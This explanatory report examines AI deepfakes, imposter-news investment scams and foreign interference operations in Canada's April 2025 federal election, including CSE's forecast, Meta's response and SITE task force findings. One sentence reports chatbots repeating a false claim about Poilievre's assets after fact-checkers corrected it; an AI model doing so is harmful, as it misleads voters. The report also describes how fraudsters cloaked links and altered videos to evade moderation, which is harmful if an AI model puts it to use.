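# AI, deepfakes and foreign interference in Canada's April 2025 federal election

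## The election and the official forecast of AI interference

Canadians elected a new House of Commons on 28 April 2025. Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, had called the election on 23 March, two weeks after the Liberal Party chose him to succeed Justin Trudeau as leader and prime minister. He faced Pierre Poilievre of the Conservatives, Jagmeet Singh of the New Democratic Party and Yves-François Blanchet of the Bloc Québécois. The Conservatives had hoped to run against Trudeau's record, ABC News reported in *Canadian PM, opponent kick off election campaigns*, but attention had moved to US President Donald Trump. Trump had put 25% tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium and, the BBC noted, wanted Canada to become the 51st US state. Carney said Trump "wants to break us so America can own us", Reuters reported in *Canadian PM Carney calls snap election, says Trump wants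 to break Canada* (2025). Turnout reached 69%, the highest since 1993, according to *Report on the 45th General Election of April 28, 2025* (Perrault, 2025). The Liberals won 169 of the 343 seats and the Conservatives 144, according to the count The Canadian Press reported the next day (Passafiume, 2025).

Foreign interference had worried Canadians well before the campaign. The term covers covert, deceptive or threatening activity by or for a foreign state that harms Canadian interests, but not open diplomacy. A public inquiry led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue examined it for more than a year. In her *Final Report*, published on 28 January, Hogue (2025) called information manipulation, "whether foreign or not", the "single biggest risk to our democracy". She found no evidence that a foreign state had changed the overall result of any election, and only a few ridings (electoral districts)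 where interference may have had some effect. Global News interpreted her warning as being about damage to Canadians' shared understanding of politics, a broader danger than lost seats.

Four federal bodies form the Security and Intelligence Threats to Elections (SITE) Task Force, which monitors threats to Canada's federal elections. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which includes the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, is Canada's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) gathers intelligence on threats to national security. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) investigates foreign interference as a crime, and Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, searches public online sources for disinformation during campaigns. The task force informs the Panel, five senior public servants who decide during a campaign whether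 an incident threatens a free and fair election and whether they must tell the public. Elections Canada, an independent agency that Chief Electoral Officer Stéphane Perrault headed in 2025, runs the vote, and the Commissioner of Canada Elections enforces election law.

When the campaign began, Meta had also been blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since 2023, in response to the Online News Act, which requires large platforms to compensate Canadian outlets for their content. In its earlier threat assessment, *Cyber threats to Canada's democratic process* (2023), CSE noted that almost half of Canadians aged 18 to 24 had relied on social media as their main news source in 2019. It judged that, without Canadian news on these platforms, young people were very likely at higher risk of encountering misleading substitutes.

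### CSE's probability scale and its judgements on Canada

Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) published its forecast, *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025), on 6 March, seventeen days before Carney called the election. Earlier editions covered all kinds of cyber threats, but this one deals only with AI, and mostly with generative AI. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in large amounts of data. The analysts used classified and open sources and stopped adding information on 27 January, before the Liberals had chosen a leader.

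CSE assigns a fixed percentage range to each probability word it uses. It says the numbers are based on logic, available information and earlier judgements, not a statistical model. The table shows these ranges alongside the main judgements on Canada.

| CSE's term | Chance | Judgements on Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–9% | None |
| Very unlikely | 10–24% | Disinformation or AI-enabled activity fundamentally undermines the election; hostile actors carry out a destructive cyber attack on election infrastructure, short of armed conflict |
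| Unlikely | 25–39% | None |
| Roughly even chance | 40–59% | None |
| Likely | 60–74% | Criminals use the election for scams and fraud; China uses AI tools to spread disinformation among voters; hackers try to steal and leak politicians' files |
| Very likely | 75–89% | China, Russia and Iran use AI tools to attempt interference; actors tied to China target Chinese-Canadian communities |
| Almost certainly | 90–99% | Domestic actors, and activists and thrill-seekers abroad, spread disinformation with AI tools; Russia and Iran give Canada lower priority than the US or UK |

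CSE's most confident prediction of AI-made disinformation concerns people with no state backing, although the conclusions of its assessment open with China, Russia and Iran. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. By CSE's figures, a deepfake was almost certain to appear, so its existence alone was not evidence of foreign involvement.

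CSE does not say whether "very likely" applies to each of the three states or to the group. If each state had a 75 to 89% chance of making an attempt, and the three decided independently, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 42 to 70%, and the chance that at least one would do so would be above 98%. Elsewhere, CSE's analysts write of what Russia and Iran would do "if these states do target Canada", and expect low-effort operations from them. This suggests that the analysts were much less confident about those two states than about China.

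CSE judged it "very unlikely" that disinformation or AI-enabled activity would fundamentally undermine a national election. Its summary defines that phrase as a chance of roughly 10 to 30%, while its chart stops at 24%. Even 10% is not tiny, and CSE did not use the lower grade available, "almost no chance". Perhaps CSE did not believe the odds were that high and meant the words to reassure, but it gave percentages so that readers would not have to guess what the words meant.

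### How CSE counted AI cases abroad

The forecast draws on a survey of 151 elections in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 124 were national elections. The other 27 come from the 2024 European Parliament election, which CSE counted as a separate vote for each member state.

CSE then looked for AI-enabled activity against those elections. It found 60 "synthetic disinformation campaigns", in which someone used generative AI to make false content for spreading online. It also found 36 known or likely cases of social botnets, groups of automated accounts that posted AI-written text or used AI-generated profile pictures. In at least 6 elections, deepfakes were used to harass or intimidate politicians. CSE reports a total of 102 cases affecting 41 elections, or 27% of those it examined. It doesn't show how it reached 102, but the three figures add up to that total, although the last counts elections and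 the first two count campaigns.

CSE defines "campaign" broadly enough to include both sustained efforts with a consistent message and "sporadic and uncoordinated" fakes about candidates. So the 60 campaigns are not all information operations, meaning coordinated efforts to spread or amplify content while hiding who is behind it. Some may have been the work of a few people with an image generator.

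Other figures are inconsistent. The summary gives 34 botnets and the body gives 36; the yearly chart (3 in 2023 and 33 in 2024) and the total of 102 both support 36. CSE also reports that synthetic disinformation campaigns hit 14% of elections in 2023 and 27% in 2024, and that generative AI disinformation hit 40 of the 151 elections over both years, or 26%. For the yearly shares to average 26%, more than nine in ten of the elections would have to fall in 2024, but 2023 had too many elections for that. These inconsistencies don't overturn the broad finding that AI use grew quickly, but the figures are not reliable enough to support detailed conclusions.

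The rate of growth is less clear. According to the 2025 edition, the 2023 edition had counted one case of generative AI targeting an election between 2021 and 2023. The text of the 2023 edition doesn't include that number. It describes reported cases of synthetic content in election disinformation only as relatively few. Its data collection ended in October 2023. The 2025 edition lists ten cases in 2023 alone, made up of seven disinformation campaigns and three botnets. Part of the increase from 1 to 102 must therefore come from a broader search and a recount of 2023. The growth within the 2025 edition is a more reliable guide because one team applied one set of definitions. By that count, disinformation campaigns rose from 7 to 53 in a year.

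In the older edition, CSE reported finding online disinformation aimed at voters in each of 146 national elections between mid-2021 and spring 2023. AI, used in 27% of elections, therefore looks like a new tool for a practice that was already universal. CSE likewise holds that generative AI has changed how people make and spread disinformation, but not their motives for doing so.

CSE warns that its data "almost certainly" undercount cases, because victims do not report all of them and some go undetected. Machine-written text is also hard to tell from human writing, and observers who can't tell the difference will both miss some AI content and mistake some human work for AI. CSE discusses only the missed AI content.

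Worldwide, CSE found AI-enabled activity of any origin in about a quarter of elections, but for Canada it put the chance of an attempt by named states at three in four or better. Part of the difference is easy to explain. Attempts outnumber reported cases, the trend was upward, and Canada's membership in NATO, the G7 and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance makes its decisions worth influencing. Canada had also been targeted before. In 2023 Spamouflage, a propaganda network that CSE considers probably Chinese, spread disinformation about dozens of members of Parliament, and it has used generative AI against Mandarin-speaking figures in Canada. Classified reporting may account for the rest of the difference, but CSE does not show how it reached the Canadian figure, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

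### Who was behind the cases, and who saw them

CSE could not credibly attribute 49% of the AI-enabled activity. It linked 19% to Russia or actors aligned with it, 17% to domestic actors, 11% to China and 2% to Iran, with 2% for everyone else. (The summary speaks of failing to attribute "the majority" of campaigns, which 49% is not.)

Among the attributed cases, Russia accounts for a little over a third, domestic actors for a third and China for about a fifth. The domestic actors included political parties. Across the whole survey, the three states in the forecast account for 32% of activity, or about 33 cases if the shares refer to the same 102 cases. States may well be responsible for some of the unattributed half, since they take more trouble than most to conceal their involvement. Domestic pranksters may also be responsible for some of it, and the data don't show the proportions. Foreign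 origin is therefore one of several possible explanations for AI-made political content, and it needs its own evidence.

Most of the foreign material also seems to have reached very few people. CSE judges it "likely" that most AI content from abroad gains no significant visibility in democracies, as was mostly the case with older kinds of foreign disinformation. Its best example is Doppelganger, an operation run since 2022 by two Russian companies with links to the state. Doppelganger imitates the websites of real newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian* and fills them with articles written by language models. German intelligence counted 700 of these sites, which drew 800,000 views between November 2023 and August 2024, or a little over 1,100 views per site. By comparison, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a real German newspaper, typically gets more than nine million views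 a month, according to a footnote in CSE's PDF edition.

One exception came in October 2024, when a Russian network that researchers call Storm-1516 released a deepfake in which a supposed former student accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of abuse. The person shown appeared to be a real student from the school where Walz had taught, so someone had probably done research first. Even so, the claim drew little attention until influential American commentators, who have the trusting followers that foreign accounts usually lack, took it up. Drawing on this case, CSE concludes that foreign content that reaches a wide audience has usually had help from domestic voices, whether or not they knew what they were passing on.

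This shifts some of the attention from the people who make AI content to those who distribute it, because AI makes fake articles cheaper to produce but doesn't bring them readers. CSE still expects foreign operators to improve, but it declines to predict which items will spread widely. It adds that because Canadians share an information space with Americans, they had already seen AI-made disinformation aimed at US voters and would almost certainly continue to see it. Such content can reach Canadian voters even if no one is trying to interfere in a Canadian election.

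### What would count for and against the forecast

The central judgement was that China, Russia and Iran would use AI tools to attempt interference. Confirming it requires evidence that AI made or spread the content and that one of the three states was responsible for that same activity. A Chinese operation staffed by people copying and pasting would confirm foreign interference but not the use of AI, while a deepfake of unknown origin would leave state responsibility unproven.

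Finding no AI interference would be weaker evidence against the forecast than it might seem, because CSE fails to attribute much activity and detection works poorly. In 2023 the agency already thought it very likely that the capacity to make deepfakes exceeded its ability to detect them. A null result should still lower confidence in the forecast, since otherwise nothing could show it was wrong. The SITE task force has access to intelligence that academics lack, and it would be looking throughout the campaign. If it caught these states interfering without AI, the estimate of 75 to 89% was probably too high.

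CSE's definition of "AI-enabled" also makes the forecast hard to test, because it covers predictive AI, which finds patterns in data and sorts people or content, as well as generative AI. CSE describes Russian agencies buying Meta's targeted adverts as an example of reliance on predictive AI. By that standard, nearly any foreign group that paid to promote a post in Canada would satisfy the forecast. A fair test should require more, such as AI-generated content or AI-run accounts.

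CSE's forecast that nothing would fundamentally undermine the election is hard to check because CSE never defines that threshold. The nearest official standard is the one the Panel uses to decide whether to announce that an election is under threat. An announcement would be strong evidence against CSE's forecast, but silence would be only weak evidence for it. Hogue explains that the bar is deliberately high because an announcement could itself damage confidence or look partisan, and in 2019 the Panel found some foreign interference but made no announcement. CSE also gave the good outcome a chance of at least 70%, and one uneventful election could not show whether the true chance was closer to 70% or 99%.

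This test would not detect slower harm. DFRLab's *An existential threat* (2025), a review of Hogue's findings, describes the overall effect of disinformation as a gradual loss of public confidence, with possible effects in smaller ridings. Detecting either would take surveys repeated over years or close study of local results. Counting deepfakes, or even their views, would not be enough, because those counts do not show whether anyone changed their vote.

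CSE's forecast about crime is modest and easy to confirm. It thought criminals were likely to exploit the election for fraud "without being uniquely focused" on it. An advert that put a party leader's face on a fake investment scheme would support the first part of the forecast, and the same scheme running in other countries with other politicians' faces would support the second. Evidence that the fraudsters were working for a foreign government would count against the forecast and make the case one of interference rather than crime. The claim that Russia and Iran rank Canada below the US and UK is a comparison, so evidence from Canada alone cannot settle it. Recycled material and clumsy fakes would be consistent with that claim, while a forgery aimed at a Canadian candidate and as carefully researched as the one of Walz would count against it.

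Researchers could test CSE's judgement about attention by tracing how AI content from abroad spread. The judgement would look right if such content got little attention or spread widely only after a popular commentator shared it, and weaker if the content reached a large Canadian audience without help from well-known Canadian or American accounts.

CSE's warning about sexual deepfakes is the hardest to test. In the six elections where CSE found AI harassment, every deepfake was sexual, and the targets were mainly women and LGBT people in politics. British media reported in June 2024 that 400 altered pornographic pictures of more than 30 prominent women politicians were online. CSE attributes most of this material to criminals and other non-state actors. It thinks most of it was not part of an influence campaign, though on at least one occasion someone probably planted it to sabotage a candidate.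 CSE expected the material to keep spreading in Canada unless the law changed. Counting known cases would only partly test that prediction, because victims have good reasons to keep quiet. CSE's concern is that the targets will withdraw from politics, and election results don't show which women decided not to run.

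## Fake news adverts and deepfake videos of party leaders

CSE had thought it likely that criminals would use the election for fraud, and they did. Throughout the campaign, people who have not been publicly identified ran hundreds of imposter news adverts, paid posts that copy the name, logo or design of a real news outlet. Most of those that researchers found were on Facebook, where Meta was blocking real outlets. The adverts generally led to a fake investment platform, and many featured deepfakes of Mark Carney. The fullest account comes from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, which published studies of the adverts on 18 and 25 April and a longer report in October.

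### From the advert to the payment

Each advert needed a Facebook page to post it. Patriquin and Temperton (2025) reported in *Scam political ads on Facebook take a dark turn*, for the Canadian business news site The Logic, that the operators created many pages during the campaign and apparently hijacked others, including those of a Spanish sticker firm and a hotel in Phnom Penh. Some new pages had names like "Red Leaf Report". Three quarters of the pages the Observatory examined had fewer than ten followers, so nearly all of the audience for these pages had to come from paid promotion.

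The most elaborate adverts were videos. *Facebook is being flooded with deepfake news reports about Mark Carney* (Patriquin, 2025) describes a three-minute fake CBC report in which a deepfake of the journalist Rosemary Barton introduces a deepfake Elon Musk, who accuses a deepfake Carney of lying about a "passive income" scheme. CBC News' *Fake election news ads are luring people into investment schemes* describes a video in which a fake Carney promises that "none of the investors will lose their money". Other adverts had only a picture and a headline, such as "Carney Destroys Poilievre's Argument in Seconds!"

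Late in the campaign, some adverts showed Jagmeet Singh and Doug Ford, the premier of Ontario, with black eyes. One included the words "the tragic end of Doug Ford", and another led to a fake story about Singh's arrest. The pictures were used to draw people into the same fraud, though they looked like political smears. The usual story was that a politician was suffering for having revealed a secret way to make money.

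The page that an advert opened depended on the user's location. Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, opened one link from a Canadian internet address and found a false article about Singh. When they opened it through the United States, Mexico, Argentina, France, Croatia and Hong Kong, they got a harmless 2015 article about a musical performance each time. This would hide the fraud from any moderator who checked the link from outside Canada.

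In the version for Canadians, "Singh" says he put C$350 into a platform called Rise Deltix and now lives off the daily income. The sites asked readers for their contact details and a first payment, typically about $350. The platform's name kept changing, and one of the names, Quantum AI, had already appeared in a December 2024 warning from Ireland's central bank about deepfake investment adverts. This fits CSE's expectation that fraudsters would exploit the election but would not target only Canada.

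AI clearly made the deepfake videos, but its role in the articles is less certain. Patriquin and Temperton concluded that AI had generated all of the text. However, in *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025) traced much of one fake CBC article to a real column in the *Calgary Herald*. Another fake article copied a real CBC article about Carney's assets, and the operators turned the accompanying TikTok clip into a deepfake. Copying helped them because a suspicious reader who searched for the quotations would find them on a genuine news site.

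### Who saw the adverts, and who believed them

The researchers found pages by browsing Facebook, following up tips from the public and searching for keywords. By 18 April they had found more than 40 pages and seven deepfake videos of Carney. A week later they had found 83 pages, and the campaign total reached 100, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025). These are minimum figures. The operation may not have doubled in size when the count rose from 40 to 83, because Meta had begun removing pages faster, so each advert the team saw was more likely to come from a new page.

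Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of adverts, doesn't show how many people the operation reached in total. It gives view counts only for adverts about elections, politics or social issues, and Meta largely relies on advertisers to declare these, which the fraudsters mostly didn't do. When Meta takes down an advert that is not classed as political, the advert also disappears from the library, so each removal destroys some of the evidence. Similar adverts ran on X, but DFRLab's *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* called X's advert archive "entirely unreliable".

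One page, Money Mindset, did run adverts labelled as political. Between 4 and 9 April it ran five in French, each for one to four hours. Together they cost about C$1,000 and were shown around 10,000 times. One deepfake of Carney accounted for about half of the cost and half of the showings. If each victim made a first payment of $350, three victims would have covered the cost of all five adverts.

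English-language adverts from other pages did far better. The largest that the Observatory found drew more than 6,000 reactions, comments and shares, which the Observatory used to estimate that it had over 100,000 views. This estimate is rough because it relies on the ratio of views to reactions in earlier research with privileged access to Facebook data. The Observatory estimated total spending during the campaign at tens of thousands of dollars or more.

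The team asked a nationally representative sample of 2,656 Canadians whether, in the past month, they had seen a post or webpage that imitated a real news source. About 24% said yes, 51% said no and 24% were unsure. Of those who said yes, 60% had recognised the fake immediately and 40% only later. So about one Canadian in ten (40% of 24%) remembered being taken in at first, although "later" could mean a few seconds or several days.

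The survey question covered imposter news of any kind, rather than deepfakes or these adverts in particular. The answers therefore don't support the claim, reported by both the second study and The Logic, that about a quarter of Canadians had seen the fake adverts. The survey could also have missed the people who matter most, because someone who still believed a fake CBC story would have answered "no" or "unsure".

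The researchers also classified 770 public comments under the adverts, and about three quarters warned that the content was fake. This probably overstates how sceptical viewers were, as Lavigne and colleagues acknowledge, because people who spot a fraud have more reason to comment than people who scroll past it. The comments are even weaker evidence about the few who filled in the contact form. The Observatory's studies do not report how many people paid or how much they lost.

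### Meta's response

By 16 April Meta had disabled about 40% of the pages the team had found. On 24 April the share rose from 41% in the morning to 55% by the end of the day, as Meta disabled that morning's new pages. More than a third of the pages found during the campaign were still online when it ended, and the team found over a hundred more in the following month. In August Laprise (2025) reported that Facebook was still carrying paid posts in which a deepfake Carney offered an investment, by then priced at $355.

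Removing a page does not stop another page from posting the same video. A platform can block exact copies by computing a hash, a short code derived from the file, and rejecting any upload with the same code. But changing a single pixel can change the code. The researchers saw one fake CBC broadcast with Carney on 10, 11, 13 and 16 April, each time with small alterations such as a zoom or added bands. Patriquin and Temperton reported a fake CTV advert to Facebook, which took it down, but a near-identical one soon appeared.

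Lavigne and colleagues argued that Meta could have caught many of these adverts without waiting for reports. In less than an hour, they wrote a script that showed 90 screenshots of adverts to LLaVA, a free AI model that interprets images and can run on a laptop. The script ran the model three times on each screenshot and used the majority answer. They report that it identified 94% of adverts as political, missing three, and 90% as showing politicians, missing seven.

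The researchers give no false-alarm rate. If the percentages refer to all 90 screenshots, they imply about two false alarms on each question. But the researchers had collected those screenshots while investigating this fraud. Most adverts on Facebook have nothing to do with politics, so even a small error rate would flag many honest businesses. Instead of banning every flagged advert, Meta could have verified the buyer's identity, as it already does for political adverts. That would have removed the main advantage of declaring the adverts non-political.

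Meta's spokesperson, Julia Perreira, told The Logic that company policy forbids adverts that try to scam people or impersonate people and brands, and called such fraud "an ongoing industry-wide challenge". Meta also said it was investigating and continuing to invest in new technology. Since January 2025 it had required political advertisers to disclose digitally altered media. That rule also depends on the advertiser's honesty, and the fraudulent adverts generally carried no such label.

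### Motive and origin

The Observatory concluded in its first study and its October report that the operators mainly wanted money. The political content seems to have come from following the news. Headlines were about Trump's tariffs early in the campaign, the leaders' debates in mid-April and then the result. After the election the operators moved on to King Charles's speech from the throne, which suggests that they were not trying to influence the vote.

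The content favoured Carney, though inconsistently. Most headlines praised him at Poilievre's expense, and some pages used the Liberal logo, but one of the linked articles called him "an out-of-touch elite". Many of the comments that did not identify the adverts as fake were hostile to him, his party or the CBC. Even if the adverts changed some opinions, it is hard to say which party gained.

The evidence on origin is weaker. Of the pages still online in the last week, none listed Canada as its location and nearly 40% listed no location. The others most often listed the United States, Ukraine or Vietnam, but Meta had not verified those entries. Eleven of the 14 web domains the team traced led to California through Cloudflare, but this is almost no evidence of who ran them, because Cloudflare relays traffic for websites all over the world.

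Several clues point to Russian speakers. Some of the fake CBC pages contained lines of code in Cyrillic, which the research group Reset Tech took as a sign of "possible Russian involvement". It attributed one of the investment brands, with high confidence, to Russian-speaking fraudsters in eastern Europe. According to DFRLab, CBC had traced the operation to a Russian name server and, until October 2024, to a hosting server in the Moscow area. When similar adverts about Poilievre and Singh appeared on X before the campaign, CTV News reported that they seemed to belong to a "Russian-backed scheme". If that means backed by the Russian state, it goes too far, because criminals can write in Russian and rent servers in Moscow without working for the government, and no one has published evidence that these did.

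In the second study, Lavigne and colleagues reached no conclusion about motive but raised a different suspicion, that the operation might be singling out Canada. They argued that a fraudster who only wanted more clicks would have shown a Spanish version to visitors from Mexico and a French one to visitors from France. But an advert bought for Canadians needs only a Canadian landing page, and operators can use other links in other countries. The Observatory also reported in October that it had found pages that had promoted similar scams in several countries, which weakens the case that Canada was singled out.

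### Fakes of leaders outside the adverts

One deepfake of Carney drew millions of views but probably came too late to affect the vote. Its maker took footage of Carney's 27 March speech on US tariffs and replaced the sound with a voice from Fish Audio, an AI voice-cloning tool. In the fake audio, Carney says that cars made before 2000 will gradually disappear from Canadian roads, starting on 1 June. The TikTok post carried an AI label, but many copies did not. Malashenko (2025) ran the clip through two detection tools for *Video Does NOT Capture Canada's Carney Authentic Speech About Banning Cars*, and both found signs of an AI-generated voice.

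Sources disagree about when the deepfake of the prime minister announcing a ban on cars first appeared. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* places its first surge on the day before the vote. But the earliest TikTok version that Czopek (2025), in *Manipulated audio sparks False narrative that Canadian PM announced ban on cars*, could find dated from 3 May, five days after the vote. All the view counts that can be dated are also from after the election. Two posts on X on 4 May received about 2.4 million and 1.5 million views, and a TikTok commentator who repeated the claim on 5 May, without the footage, received almost 4 million. The original had passed two million views when DFRLab examined it, but DFRLab gives no breakdown by day. At most, some of those views came before the vote, and none did if the video first appeared on 3 May.

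Fake pictures linking Carney to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein circulated during the campaign. They built on genuine photographs of Carney and Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's former partner, at a music festival in 2013. AI-made images then showed Carney in a swimming pool with Epstein. The false story of close ties between the two men drew more than 19 million views on X, but that figure includes posts with real photographs or none. The Media Ecosystem Observatory attributes the story's initial spread to popular right-wing influencers and found that suspicious accounts received less than 1% of the views. DisinfoWatch reported that the story also came up offline, when a heckler shouted an accusation about Epstein at Carney during a rally in Kitchener, Ontario, in late March.

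Other fakes were cruder or made no attempt to deceive. DFRLab noted that an image of Carney made with Grok, X's AI tool, circulated under the hashtag #CarneyLies before the campaign. AI-written articles falsely claimed that Poilievre had $25 million in assets, and chatbots kept repeating the figure after fact-checkers corrected it. The Observatory and a partner laboratory examined nearly 700 TikTok accounts that often posted about the election. About 30% showed no identifiable person or published mainly AI-generated content, much of it memes.

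### How common the fakes were, and whether they mattered

Halfway through the campaign, CTV News' *Surprises and old patterns* (2025) reported that deepfakes were less common than feared. Heidi Tworek, a professor at the University of British Columbia, said there did not seem to be much AI-generated material on social media, but that her impression was anecdotal and more might be circulating in private channels. Two days after the vote, Marketplace (2025) quoted the media researcher Taylor Owen describing fake images and videos of the leaders as "widespread". The programme said most of this material promoted things like cryptocurrency scams. Both accounts could be right if AI fakes were common in fraud and much rarer in political persuasion.

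*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how common deepfakes were. The researchers ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April and flagged 5.9% as deepfakes, a term they use for any AI-generated image, whether or not it shows a real person. The rate was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky.

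In a test on 1,220 hand-checked images, the detector caught 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real pictures. Correcting for both errors raises the estimated overall share of fakes to about 6.6%. At these error rates, roughly one in eight flagged images was probably genuine, and on Bluesky more than one in three. Across all platforms, the detector flagged 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts and 3.9% from left-leaning ones, but many of the left-leaning accounts were on Bluesky, where such images were rare. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%.

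These images received only 0.5% of the views on X, and the politically harmful ones received 0.1%. Fabricated scenes that looked like real news were uncommon but drew more views than most other political types, so the average understates the reach of the images most likely to mislead. The study did not cover Facebook, TikTok or video, so it provides little evidence about the adverts or the car video.

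The Media Ecosystem Observatory concluded in October that convincing deepfakes had been rare outside the adverts, and that the adverts were unlikely to have had a significant effect on the result. It reasoned that most people who remembered seeing imposter news had recognised it at once, and that earlier research finds election adverts have little effect on how people vote. The inference is sensible but indirect, since no one compared the votes of people who had seen the adverts with those of similar people who had not. The researchers were more concerned about trust in leaders, news outlets and elections. One prominent influencer had told followers that the adverts were foreign interference and could change the outcome. Before the vote, 84% of Canadians were at least moderately concerned about misleading AI content in elections, compared with 81% after it.

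## Foreign operations found during the campaign, and the part AI played

The SITE task force monitored the campaign for interference by foreign states and later publicly described three operations: posts about Mark Carney on the Chinese platform WeChat, a campaign against the Conservative candidate Joe Tay, and a network of websites that recycled Russian state media. Officials linked the first two to China and the third to Russia. They saw no significant use of generative AI by any hostile state.

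### How the monitoring worked

The task force watched the election from 24 March until a week after the vote. It combined intelligence with public online sources and reports from parties and candidates. It sent its findings to the Panel in 31 daily situation reports, according to the *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election*. The Government of Canada (2025) released that report on 2 October, with the task force's after-action report as an annex.

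A committee of assistant deputy ministers met 27 times to review the situation reports and suggest responses. The Panel met eight times between 24 March and 30 April. Its members were the clerk of the Privy Council (the head of the public service), the prime minister's national security adviser, and the top officials of the justice, public safety and foreign ministries. They decided by consensus and did not need the prime minister's approval to speak to the parties.

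The Panel never announced in 2025 that the election was under threat. When judging an incident, it considered how far the material had spread, how credible it was, how long it was likely to last and how sure officials were of their intelligence. It used five weekly press briefings between 24 March and 21 April as a new, less dramatic way for officials to discuss incidents that fell short of the threshold for an announcement. Reviewers of the two previous elections, and later Hogue, had recommended telling the public more.

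The threshold for warning a political party was even lower. Nathalie Drouin, the national security adviser, told MPs that the Panel would share any credible information that could help a target resist interference (House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs, *Evidence, Number 019*, 2026).

### WeChat posts about Carney

Youli-Youmian is the most popular news account on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social media app. The task force detected bursts of apparently coordinated activity around the account's articles about Carney on 10 March, the day after he became Liberal leader, and on 25 March, two days into the campaign. In the second burst, 30 smaller accounts promoted the articles, which made them easier to find. Intelligence linked Youli-Youmian to the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, a Chinese Communist Party body that oversees the police and courts.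 The account had earlier targeted the Conservative MP Michael Chong and Chrystia Freeland, one of Carney's rivals for the Liberal leadership.

The task force estimated that people viewed the articles one to three million times. It counted 85,000 to 130,000 interactions with them, but could not tell how much of this activity came from Canada. Drouin accepted an MP's figure of more than a million WeChat users in Canada. The app has more than a billion users worldwide, so if the readers were a random sample of them, only about 1,000 to 3,000 views would have come from Canada. But articles about Canada's prime minister would interest Chinese speakers in Canada more than most users, so the real number could be many times higher.

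The operation's aim is also unclear. Officials said it spread "contrasting narratives" about Carney. Michael Cooper, a Conservative MP who had read a translation of one of the main articles, told the committee that the coverage was largely flattering and called Carney a tough guy and a saviour. He objected that the official notice presented Carney as a target and left out the praise. David Morrison, the deputy foreign minister and a member of the Panel, replied that officials had found only two articles, one fairly positive and the other much more negative. He said officials had disclosed the articles because of the link to the Chinese state, not because of how they portrayed Carney.

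Morrison's reason fits the idea of an information operation, since the content of one can be true or even friendly. But Cooper's complaint has some merit, because a voter who heard only that a Chinese operation had "targeted" Carney could easily have concluded that Beijing wanted him to lose.

Officials revealed the operation on 7 April and published an explanation in English, French, and simplified and traditional Chinese. They also contacted the Liberal Party, WeChat's owner Tencent, and Chinese diplomats. They gave no evidence that AI had written the articles or run the 30 accounts. Youli-Youmian already had a large audience, while Doppelganger's AI-written newspaper sites had failed to attract one.

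### The campaign against Joe Tay

Tay, a supporter of democracy in Hong Kong, was the Conservative candidate in the Toronto riding of Don Valley North. In late December 2024, Hong Kong police issued a warrant for his arrest and offered a bounty of HK$1 million, about C$185,000. They accused him of "inciting secession" and "colluding with foreign forces". Canadian officials called what followed transnational repression, meaning a state's intimidation or punishment of critics who live abroad.

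Part of the operation resembled the one on WeChat. Accounts working together spread news of the warrant and bounty, along with posts questioning Tay's competence, on several social media platforms and Chinese-language news sites. The task force also found that certain China-based platforms filtered searches for his name in Chinese characters. Anyone who looked him up there found only material about the warrant and bounty, which could mislead voters without any invented facts or deepfakes.

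Intelligence connected one of the accounts to Chinese government authorities and to pro-Beijing groups in Hong Kong, but the task force did not publicly attribute the others. Saliou Babou, who runs the foreign ministry's unit for detecting information threats, put total engagement in the thousands to tens of thousands of views, likes and shares (House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs, *Evidence, Number 021*, 2026). Interest in the bounty was high in December but fell before the campaign began.

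The low engagement made officials reluctant to publicise the case. At the briefing on 31 March they spoke about transnational repression without mentioning Tay, to protect his privacy and avoid spreading the attacks. On 17 April the Panel decided that the election was not under threat, in Don Valley North or elsewhere, but that the public should know because so many incidents had accumulated. Officials named Tay and China on 21 April, a week before election day. By the end of the campaign they had also briefed the Conservatives twice, shared their findings with Tencent and Meta, and raised the matter with Chinese diplomats.

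Tay also described intimidation offline. According to Cooper's summary of his committee testimony, one supporter received a parcel containing a dress splattered with red paint and stabbed through the chest. Someone watched Tay's home at least once. People went door to door spreading false stories about him, including in homes for Chinese seniors, where Tay reported a significant drop in voting. The RCMP warned him that it was unsafe to canvass.

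Tay believed that China's consulate in Toronto was involved and had summoned some of his supporters. Morrison said he knew of no intelligence supporting this and could not recall the Panel ever hearing it. Greg O'Hayon of the RCMP confirmed to the committee that officers had visited Tay at home early on about threats to his safety and that the force had opened a criminal investigation, but would not say whether it was ongoing. The evidence for foreign direction is therefore much stronger for the online campaign than for the parcel or the visits to seniors' homes.

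None of the tactics in either account required AI. The online posts were menacing because of the bounty, which a real police force had offered.

### Websites that recycled Russian state media

Throughout the campaign, a network of websites republished material about Canadian candidates from Russian government-controlled outlets while obscuring its source. Most of it concerned Carney. Very few people viewed or shared it, and the task force thought Canadians were unlikely to have seen it.

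Officials decided that naming the sites would give them attention they had not attracted on their own. At the 7 April briefing, officials described such tactics and the actors who usually use them, but did not identify the network or say who was behind it. They also briefed the parties in general terms. The October report attributed the activity to Russia, still without naming the sites.

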